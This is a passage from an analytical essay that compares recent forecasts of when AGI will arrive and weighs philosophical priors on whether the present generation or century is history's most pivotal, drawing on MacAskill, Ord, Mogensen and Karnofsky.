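A date within the present generation can arise by chance more than 5 percent of the time. If meaningless fits gave dates spread evenly over the next 300 years, one in ten would fall within the next 30, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent fits did so would be 88 percent. Forecasters can guard against this by choosing the series and the curve before looking at the results, or by publishing every fit they tried. Readers who know the number of attempts can also apply a stricter standard to each. With 20 trends, accepting only results that had at most a 0.25 percent chance of arising by luck lowers the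 risk of a false alarm to about 5 percent.

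## Do AI forecasts place the turning point within present lifetimes?

AI forecasters can name a future turning point, such as the first machine that does every job better than a person, rather than look for one in a list of past events. They can then estimate how likely it is by a given year. Most recent forecasts of this kind place the event within the lifetimes of people now alive, but their dates differ by decades and they are not all about the same event.

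### The latest forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its definition requires a company to sell a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

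AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published in leading AI venues. It released its fourth round in September 2026, based on answers that 1,580 respondents gave in December 2024. The survey asks about "high-level machine intelligence", when AI can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", when people could build machines that do the same for any occupation. Respondents thought the first was 50 percent likely by 2042 and the second by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why they are 56 years apart.

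In July 2026, the median forecast of about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system must, among other things, assemble a model car. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

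We can compare these forecasts by estimating the probability each implies that AGI will arrive in the coming generation, the 30 years to the end of 2056. For the expert panel, a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065 gives 60 percent by 2056 if AGI comes this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent probability that it does gives 48 percent. This treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's opinion. For the superforecasters, moving all the dates three years earlier gives 52 percent.

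For the other forecasts we can assume a constant yearly chance. If the median is m years away, the chance that the event happens within 30 years is then

1 − 2^(−30/m)

The assumption of a constant yearly chance is crude, but it fits the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047. At a constant yearly chance, that implies a 10 percent chance by 2027, and respondents also gave 2027 as their 10 percent date.

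| Forecast | Asked | Event | Answer | Chance by end of 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | 48% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | 52% |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2042 | 69% |
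| AI Impacts, AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2098 | About 25% |
| Metaculus, public forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | 96% |
| Lifland and colleagues, six authors | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown | Over 99% |

The last two figures are probably higher than these forecasters would give. People who name an early median usually also allow for a long delay, which a constant yearly chance almost rules out.

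A child born in 2026 will turn 73 in 2099, so the panel's 80 percent is roughly its chance of AGI within the lifetime of today's children. The panel puts the chance within a single generation at only about half. The wording of the question matters as much as who answers it, since one survey yields both 69 percent and 25 percent. AGI may also not be much of a turning point under some definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers, which defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of these researchers, 22 percent said it already exists and another 44 percent expected it within five years. If the 22 percent are right, AGI in this sense can arrive without an immediate break in history.

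### From task lengths to a date

Some forecasts start from a measured trend instead of an opinion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then works out a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. In February 2026 the longest horizon was about 12 hours, for a model from the AI company Anthropic. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but more recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses 4 to 4.5 months.

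Two candidates for the threshold that turns this exponential into a date are 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and 200,000 hours, which is longer than two whole careers. Multiplying the doubling time by log₂(K/N), as before, gives:

| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 200,000 hours | 14.0 | Late 2030 | 2034 |

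The thresholds differ by a factor of 100, yet all four dates fall within about six years. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about four years to push the 2,000-hour date beyond 2056, and to a little over two years to do the same for the 200,000-hour date. So uncertainty about the threshold alone hardly affects whether the date falls within the present generation. The forecast fails if the trend slows drastically or stops, or if no horizon of any length marks a turning point.

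It is hard to judge from METR's data whether the trend will last. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a forecaster who extends the trend to 2,000 hours is extrapolating to 125 times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for most work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours but, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, an 80 percent horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes. With a gap of that size, requiring 80 percent success delays each forecast date by about 10 months if horizons double every four months, and by nearly a year and a half if they double every seven. Nobody knows how large the gap is at 99 percent.

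The threshold is even less well supported. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, try to predict the "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than do without it. They admit that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to this, or whether any finite one does. If none does, an exponential trend would never reach the automated coder. A hyperbolic trend could still pass every finite horizon by a definite date, but they report strong disagreement about how much the trend will speed up.

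They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at 2, assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and treats an uplift of 20 as the sign of an automated coder. At that rate, the gain would take 21 months to rise from 1 to 19 (4.2 doublings), so counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

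These inputs are fairly uncertain. The doubling time is based largely on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, and Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present uplift is 1.04. But even starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. As with Kurzweil's threshold for computers, the date is less doubtful than the claim about what follows, because an AI company without human programmers might change the world or might only produce a lot of software.

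### Can the inputs keep growing?

Another argument for singling out the coming years doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. AI has improved largely because developers have used more computing power, researchers and money each year. These inputs have been growing far faster than the economy, which can't go on for long. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts that revenue at about $65 billion in September 2026. Three more years of growth at the same rate would take it to $65 trillion, more than half of current world output.

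Suppose nobody knows how much input transformative AI requires, so each doubling of inputs has the same chance of being enough. The yearly chance of a breakthrough is then highest when inputs are doubling fastest.

In an invented example, the inputs double every year for six more years and every 20 years after that, and each doubling has a 5 percent chance of bringing a breakthrough. The chance of a breakthrough is 26 percent in the first six years and, if none occurs, 6 percent in the following 24. This gives the present generation a total chance of 31 percent. If there is still no breakthrough, the next generation's chance is 7 percent. If the assumptions hold, this argument favours the present generation over the next, unlike Christiano's rule for doublings of economic output.

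Models built on computing power show a milder version of the pattern. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a 2023 model by the research institute Epoch AI, which extrapolates past trends in the inputs and uses the way AI performance improves with scale to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would require. Its default settings give a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 70 percent by 2050. That is about 5 percent a year until 2036 and, if it has not arrived by then, 3.6 percent a year afterwards. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power and human labour to slow over time, which spreads the late part of its forecast over more years.

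The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling has an equal chance of producing AGI. More than half of the researchers in the October survey thought that AGI requires a fundamental discovery. If that discovery depends on someone having the right idea, more computing power may not bring it much closer, and the yearly chance of reaching AGI need not peak soon.

Even if the chance of a breakthrough peaks in the present generation, it could be low. If each doubling had a 0.5 percent chance of bringing a breakthrough instead of 5 percent, the present generation's chance would be about 3.5 percent, still higher than the next generation's.

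We also can't tell when the slowdown will come, and forecasters of other trends have tended to predict slowdowns too early. If the inputs keep doubling every year for a decade longer than expected, the peak lasts a decade longer too. Todd argued in March 2025 that the main drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

AI could also relieve the shortage of researchers, because companies can copy software while the supply of human researchers grows slowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI caused most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If that continued, total research effort could grow faster even while the number of human researchers levelled off, and the yearly chance of a turning point would rise instead of falling.

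### A forecast that ignores the trends

Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021) asks what we should expect if we knew almost nothing about AI. Its hypothetical forecaster went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learns each year how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet succeeded. Karnofsky compares the task to the sunrise problem, estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from only the number of days it has risen before.

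The classic solution is Laplace's rule of succession. It begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

m/(n + m + 1)

If each year counts as one attempt, there had been 65 failures by 2021, so the chance of success by 2036 was 15/81, or about 19 percent. The plain rule gives probabilities that are too high, because it would have given AI researchers a 50 percent chance in their first year. Davidson used versions that give lower ones. His best guess for AGI was 8 percent by 2036 (with a range of 1 to 18 percent), 13 percent by 2060 (3 to 25) and 20 percent by 2100 (5 to 35). If we interpolate and allow for the lack of success since 2021, his best guesses imply about a 10 percent chance of AGI in the next 30 years.

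The start date strongly affects the forecast when attempts to build AI are counted in years. If people had been trying for 10,000 years, the plain rule would give only a 0.3 percent chance of success in the next 30. Karnofsky points out that the start date matters much less when attempts are counted in researcher time or computing power, because people have supplied so much of both recently and the coming decades will add a large share of the total.

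A more serious weakness is that the rule is based only on the fact that people have failed, not on why. It would give the same chance of success to an equally young effort to build a perpetual motion machine. It also gives higher chances to generations near the start of any project. In 1986, after 30 years of AI research, the plain rule gave a 49 percent chance of success in the next 30 years. In 2026 it gives 30 percent.

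Davidson's estimates are still useful as a prior. Moving from his 10 percent to the expert panel's 48 percent takes a Bayes factor of about 8, and the progress in AI since 2021 seems to be enough evidence to justify that. The claim that AGI will arrive within a generation therefore needs fairly little further support, at least for someone who accepts 1956 as the starting date.

### Do the forecasts confirm one another?

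Several of the forecasts rely on the same evidence. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and many forecasters moved their dates earlier after reading it. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their new forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covers similar revisions by others in *Quickly, There's No Time*, though he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders who revised their forecasts were therefore largely trusting METR's reading of that evidence, so their revisions should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

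Agreement between methods can be just as misleading. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted when the automated coder would arrive using three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date, and became more confident. But the same few people chose the settings for all three, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to a co-author on one of them. The forecasters acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing.

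Less than three months later, all six authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had previously given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. They report that a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's assessment had less than a 4 percent chance under even their most aggressive model. One of their new estimates comes from the same model, restricted to the runs that match METR's figures. That is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is basically sound, but the low probability it assigned to such a speed-up is also a reason to doubt the model.

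The forecasters form a small community. Many of the reports behind Karnofsky's 2021 estimates came from his own organisation, Open Philanthropy. In *AI Timelines*, he accepts the criticism that the discussion is "small, homogeneous and insular", but notes that outside experts reviewed most of the reports.

The surveys include more people, but AI Impacts had a response rate of only 10 percent, and its researchers suspect that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented. Larger samples don't produce agreement, either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. The experts are evidently not all copying one another, but they expect very different futures, which a median of 2050 doesn't show.

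### How the dates have moved

AI forecasts have mostly moved earlier over time, unlike the turning points produced by exponential growth, which recede as the observer moves forward. Portfolio gives the AI Impacts median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The remaining time fell from 45 years to 18 over those eight years. A forecaster who can predict that their next date will be earlier should move the date now, so this record suggests that researchers reacted too slowly. But most of the change came in a single jump between 2022 and 2023, and the respondents were not the same people each time.

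Forecasts from both models and company leaders have moved toward earlier dates. In 2021, Karnofsky's preferred model was Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, which estimates when it will be affordable to train an AI model as large as the human brain on the hardest human tasks. It gave a 50 percent chance by 2055, while Epoch's later model gave the same chance by 2036. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, and in two to three by October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he intends some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his words are not purely a forecast. His co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in November, according to Inc. Russia.

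Some dates have also moved later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder back to an earlier date, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the threshold changed from a horizon of three years of work to one year. We therefore can't correct for slow reactions just by assuming that the dates will keep getting earlier.

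Todd checked recent short-term forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated the pace of progress. He had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with the company's AI. Inc. Russia reports that the proof has passed independent technical checks, though the institute that offers a prize for solving the problem has not yet accepted it.

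These errors are a good reason to think the dates in the older surveys are too late. The expert panel also gave its median of 2050 before the summer of 2026, so a new round might well produce an earlier date. But while forecasters underestimated what AI could do in tests, Todd notes that most were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A turning point in history depends on such effects, so the errors in the test forecasts should change its estimated date less than they change the date for AGI.

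### From a date to importance

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how much AI would affect society, using the journalist Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their impact. On average, the experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of having an impact by 2040 at least comparable to that of agriculture, including an 11 percent chance of one comparable to the rise of humans. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 21 percent chance that the panel will recognise it by 2040. They seem to think that AI could transform the world without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI, or before most of the panel agrees that it has.

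Karnofsky goes further and reasons from the arrival of AI to the importance of the century in three steps. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 2/3. If it arrives, he gives each part of his definition of the most important century at least a 50 percent chance in turn: that humans soon stop being the main force in world events and, if they do, that whatever replaces them will be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Taking the lowest values,

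2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17 percent

The first two steps alone give 33 percent, which explains why he claims a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another".

The product is smaller for a single generation. Karnofsky's dates imply about a 43 percent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2056, which makes the product 11 percent. The expert panel's 48 percent makes it 12 percent. If transformative AI were certain to arrive by then, the product would still be only 25 percent, so even the recent dramatic revisions to AI dates cannot raise it above that. The other two steps are Karnofsky's judgements about a world that nobody has seen, and METR's trend and the surveys of arrival dates contain no information about the third step.

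Even if every step of the argument holds, it does not quite show that this century is the most important. AI could arrive this century and change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but a later century could still matter more. If three more changes of the same size follow in later centuries, and we have no reason to think any one of the four matters more than the others, the chance that the arrival of AI is the most important is one in four. An earlier century might also have mattered more, for example if its wars decided which countries would one day build AI.

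Karnofsky's best answer is that AI able to automate research could compress centuries of discovery into a few decades, bringing the later changes into this century as well. That would support his claim about the century more than a claim about a single generation, since the changes could be spread over 70 years. It also requires a very large speed-up. His third step offers stronger support, because a civilisation that stayed stable for billions of years would leave people in later centuries little to decide. But in his wording, whatever takes over need only be *able* to create such a civilisation. If it waited 300 years, people in the meantime could still change the outcome.

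## How improbable is it, before the evidence, that now is the pivotal time?

Karnofsky's figure of about one in six for this century is based on judgements about AI. Even without assessing those judgements, one could object that there may be millions of centuries and only one can be the most important. MacAskill developed this objection into the best-known argument against the hinge of history hypothesis. The argument's strength depends on the prior probability, and writers have discussed priors for a single century ranging from about 5 percent to less than one in ten million.

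### MacAskill's base-rate argument

MacAskill counts people rather than centuries. His argument goes as follows:

1. Before considering any evidence about our own time, we should reason as if someone had picked us at random from all the people who will ever live.
2. If humanity survives the next few centuries, the number of people who will ever live is astronomical.
3. The prior probability that we are among the most influential of them is therefore tiny.
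4. The evidence that we are is too weak to overcome such a prior.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the rule in step 1 the self-sampling assumption. It implies that in a population of n people, your prior probability of being among the m who have the most of some quality is m/n, just as the party guest had a 4 in 20 chance of being among those the host admires.

For step 2, MacAskill assumes that the Earth stays habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people per century, that makes 10^16 people. If humanity also settled 0.1 percent of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each, the total would be about 10^24. The chance of being among the million most influential is then

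10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18

This is roughly the chance of drawing a royal flush from a shuffled pack three times in a row. If only 100 trillion people ever live, the chance is still one in 100 million. MacAskill does not need to say how likely an astronomical future is, because he makes such a future part of the hypothesis he is testing.

Evidence can justify believing something that had a tiny prior probability. Every order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe the order we see on the table. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds the claim that we live at the hinge of history "fishy" in the same way, because bad reasoning is an obvious alternative explanation. Events of our own time are more vivid to us than the distant past or future, and people who want more done about extinction risk have a motive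 to exaggerate it. Raising the probability that we live at the hinge from 1 in 100 million to 10 percent would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million, so he concludes that the apparent evidence is almost certainly a false positive.

### The evidence that MacAskill accepts

MacAskill thinks that some facts about the present should move our estimate far from the prior. One is that everyone still lives on a single planet. A single disaster could kill us all, and one person can reach almost anyone else within seconds. Neither would be true of a civilisation spread across the galaxy, where any given sum of money would also be a smaller share of the total.

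He also gives reasons not to put too much weight on this. The chance of a collision with a large asteroid is about one in 100 million a year, and astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, but he attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned AI, and a second planet would offer little protection against it. People may also stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, so the single-planet era could last hundreds of centuries.

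The other fact is the speed of economic growth. But MacAskill adds that fast growth may also make far-sighted people less influential, because a plan for the next 200 years is hard to carry out when technology keeps changing unpredictably.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill puts the prior probability that the present century is the most influential at one in a million, or one in 100,000 if that century must fall in the first tenth of history. In a footnote, he says that considerations such as our living on one planet raise this to between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he calls the range "very made-up and very unstable". That increase requires a Bayes factor of between 100 and 10,000. Yet he doubts that informal arguments about AI or extinction deserve much more than the factor of 3 he gives a clinical trial that is just statistically significant. We know for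 certain that we live on one planet, but the inference from that to our being influential is as informal as those arguments. If that inference can justify a factor of 1,000, we can hardly rule out that an argument about AI justifies a factor of 30.

### Counting centuries

Karnofsky works out a similar prior in centuries. On his figures, humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries. If our future is about as long as our past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and the chance that this one is the most important is between 1/1,000 and 1/100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions of centuries and the chance is below 1/10,000,000.

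He then takes our early position into account. If people launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 100,000 years, each of those 1,000 centuries has about a 1/1,000 chance of being the one in which it happens. He gets the same answer by assuming a 10 percent chance of a launch within the next 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. For a generation of 30 years, the chance is about 1/3,300.

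Karnofsky's estimate for this century is more than 100 times higher than 1/1,000, and he accepts that evidence has to justify the difference. But he also changes the question from which of tens of millions of centuries matters most to when one particular event will happen. The answer no longer depends on how long civilisation lasts after that event, but it does depend on the window of time he considers. A million-year window would give 1/10,000.

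Karnofsky also distrusts very low priors in general. Some people presumably will live in the most important century, and he is suspicious of any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. This doesn't seem a strong objection to a base rate. A lottery winner who hasn't yet checked her ticket should also believe that she has lost. She would be wrong, but nearly every other ticket holder who reasoned the same way would be right, and she can correct her mistake by checking her number. His better point is that people in the most important century may have no comparable way to find out that they live in it.

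### An even spread or a constant chance?

If history will contain N centuries and we spread the prior evenly over them, the chance that the present century is the most influential is 1/N. Suppose instead that each century has a 1 percent chance of an event that settles the rest of the future, such as extinction or the permanent victory of one set of values. If no such event has happened yet, the chance of one in the next century is still 1 percent, however long the future may be.

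| Total number of centuries | Even spread | Constant chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.00001% | 1% |

For a single generation, the constant chance comes to 0.3 percent.

The even spread gives a century a million years from now the same chance of being pivotal as ours. Suppose instead that each century has a 1 percent chance of the event occurring, if it hasn't already. There is then a 50 percent chance that it occurs within 69 centuries. Distant centuries are unlikely to be pivotal, because the event will probably have happened before them.

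But the 1 percent figure itself needs support. Ord counts about 2,000 centuries since *Homo sapiens* appeared. If each had carried a 1 percent chance, the probability of getting this far without such an event would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The chance must have been much lower for most of history. Someone who puts it at 1 percent now is claiming that it has risen, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, and is therefore already using evidence about the present.

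### Ord's prior and MacAskill's objections

In a comment on MacAskill's post, Ord treats the chance per century as constant but unknown, and estimates it from the record of past centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, which Davidson adapted to forecast AI, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n centuries without the event. After 2,000 centuries, that is 1/2,002. Ord prefers a variant that gives extra weight to chances near 0 and 1, and its estimate is about half as large.

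But he thinks it makes more sense to count people than centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century counts for about 1/20 of human history rather than 1/2,000. This raises the chance to 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with his preferred variant. For a generation, the figures are about 1.5 and 0.75 percent.

MacAskill replied that the method gives absurd answers for other superlatives. The first person who ever lived would have to assign a 50 percent chance to being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The probabilities also fail to add up. If there will be exactly three people, Laplace's rule gives a total chance of

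1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 3/4

that one of them is the most influential, when one of them has to be. And the result depends on whether we start counting at the origin of our species, the first cities or the industrial revolution.

Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for strength or beauty when the total population is known, but he would use it for events like extinction, which prevent anything similar from happening later. This is reasonable, but it means that Ord's figure is the chance of an event that settles the future, while MacAskill's is the chance that we are the people best placed to do good. If nobody could influence such an event, the century in which it happened would be pivotal but not influential.

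Ord was also mistaken in claiming that his prior gives the same chance to each factor of ten in time, such as centuries 1 to 10 and centuries 10 to 100. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of no event in the first n centuries is 1/(n + 1), so the first nine centuries get 90 percent, the next 90 get 9 percent and the next 900 get 0.9 percent. The prior favours early centuries so heavily that it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that nothing would have happened by now, which Ord acknowledged "reflects poorly on the prior".

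It also weakens Ord's argument from uncertainty. Ord says that if we don't know which prior to use, we should mix them, and that even a modest weight on his would make the result fairly high. A 10 percent weight on his 5 percent, for example, gives at least 0.5 percent. But MacAskill pointed out that 2,000 uneventful centuries should count against Laplace's rule itself. If the alternative is a theory on which no event could have happened so far, the weight on Laplace's rule falls from 10 percent to about 0.006 percent. If we instead divide the past into 20 periods, each with as many people as the coming one, the weight falls only to about 0.5 percent. Ord conceded that mixing the priors before looking at the record could lessen or remove the effect.

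Another commenter combined several simple patterns, some in which influence rises over time and some in which it falls. After allowing for earlier people being able to affect later ones but not the reverse, he put the probability that the pivotal time is in the past at more than 50 percent, and the probability that it is in the next ten centuries at 2 percent. That averages 0.2 percent per century, close to the bottom of MacAskill's range.

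### How much of the surprise is that we are early?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to MacAskill that it is surprising that we live in an early century, but not that an early century should be influential. If 10^24 people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in 10 trillion. If a tenth of those 100 billion live in the most influential century, the chance of living in that century is one in 100 trillion, only ten times smaller. Anyone who believes that we are early in a vast history has therefore already accepted nearly all of the improbability of living in the most influential century.

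In a school of 600 pupils, a pupil chosen at random has a 1 in 600 chance of being the youngest. If we learn that she is in the first year, with 100 others, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. Learning that she has brown hair would not change it. The self-sampling assumption likewise gives the chance for someone who does not know her place in history. We do know ours, at least counting from the beginning, so we have to ask whether it affects our chance of being unusually influential, as the pupil's year affects her chance of being the youngest, or is as irrelevant as her hair colour.

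Shlegeris thinks the chance that a time is pivotal depends on where it falls in history. Early humans were few, and a volcanic eruption might have killed them all. A civilisation that has colonised the universe will be too spread out for any one disaster to wipe out. In between, people have invented ways to destroy themselves but not yet ways to prevent it. MacAskill accepts that earlier generations should get a higher prior probability of being pivotal, but points out that having more people after you makes little difference, because the first person who ever lives has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the person in the middle.

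Knowing that we are early does not single out the present generation, because the next few centuries will also be early, and people will probably still live on one planet. MacAskill uses this point against a restricted version of the hypothesis, suggested by Greg Lewis, which compares the present only with the next thousand years, the period over which we might realistically pass on money. That period contains about 33 generations, so spreading the prior evenly gives each one 3 percent instead of one in many millions. But most of the evidence that the present is influential applies equally to the other 32 generations.

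### What if the future may be short?

Mogensen shows that if the number of centuries civilisation will last, N, is uncertain, the self-sampling assumption requires the prior to be the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. MacAskill originally made the mistake of using the second calculation in his post. He assumed a 0.01 percent chance that civilisation would last a trillion years, which gives an expected length of at least a million centuries, and so set the prior at one in a million.

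The two can be very far apart. Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation is the last and a 90 percent chance that it is the first of a million. The average number of generations is about 900,000, and 1 divided by that is roughly one in a million. But the chance that the present generation is the most influential of those still to come is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 10 percent

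because a generation with no successors wins automatically. In Mogensen's own example, a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last makes the prior for being among the million most influential at least 1 in 77,000. That is 13 orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

MacAskill corrected the post in March 2020. He now writes that the prior is 1/n *if* civilisation lasts n centuries, and that he is concerned with the combined claim that we are at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead. Mogensen's calculation doesn't make that combined claim any more probable, but it shows that MacAskill's argument doesn't undermine Parfit's version, in which humanity may not survive. However, this defence of Parfit relies on the 10 percent chance of extinction, which is itself a judgement based on evidence about nuclear weapons and other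 dangers. Also, a generation that is the most influential only because nobody comes after it has not necessarily had much influence.

Mogensen also considers a prior based on the past. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. This prior doesn't help MacAskill much, because someone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to compare the present with the future. MacAskill also believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them, so he can't treat that claim as too improbable to accept.

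### Has influence grown with knowledge?

That belief is part of MacAskill's other argument, which does not use a prior. He argues that people's influence has grown through history, mainly because they have learned more, and that knowledge will keep growing, so later people will probably be more influential than we are.

MacAskill's main comparison is with an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of the threat from asteroids and thought it natural that some people should own others. MacAskill would rather this person had saved money for us than spent it trying to improve the distant future. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers paid little attention to the ethics of future populations before Parfit's book of 1984. We are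 probably missing ideas of similar importance too.

One commenter on the post disputed the recent part of this trend, noting that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had already discussed the dangers of thinking machines and that far-sighted people in the early twentieth century feared engineered plagues. The commenter also argued that early money achieves more, because founding a field of research does more per person than enlarging it by 1 percent later. MacAskill responds to a similar point about smallpox, which the world eradicated at very low cost, by arguing that donors in 1970 could not have known which projects would succeed.

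Mogensen first objects that MacAskill's argument provides very little evidence of a trend. MacAskill compares several past dates with the present, but says little to show that, for example, people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. His comparisons mostly support the claim that the present stands out from the past, and that claim should itself have a low prior under the self-sampling assumption.

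The claim that influence grows over time is also odd, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. Mogensen thinks it is plausible only because of MacAskill's definition. Much of what people in 1600 could achieve came through their effects on later people, and MacAskill can count this as investment, which his definition excludes. Without a clear distinction between investment and direct spending, we can't tell whether influence has really risen. A natural distinction is that investment aims at the distant future and direct spending at the present. But then people who care most about the distant future should always invest, and MacAskill's original question would no longer arise.

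Mogensen's most practical criticism is that the trend, even if real, would not be a reason to invest rather than spend now. Suppose direct spending did 1 unit of good per coin in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, and investing always did exactly as much. Spending would have become a hundred times more effective, but it would have been no better or worse than investing at any date. To reach his conclusion, MacAskill would have to compare spending with investing at each date, but he only compares spending at different dates.

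The inductive argument still has some force against the claim that *this* generation is the most influential. If important knowledge is yet to come, the next generation will have more of it, and this reasoning does not depend on there being a trillion trillion descendants. But the argument provides no evidence about whether the present is pivotal, because a generation can determine the future without understanding what it is doing.

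### The doomsday argument

The self-sampling assumption also counts against a vast future. In *Doomsday revisited* (Carter, 2022), the physicist Brandon Carter recalls an argument he first presented about forty years earlier, which the philosopher John Leslie made known as the "doomsday argument". Carter assumes that each of us was equally likely to be any human who ever lives. We should therefore expect the number of people still to come to be comparable to the number who have already lived.

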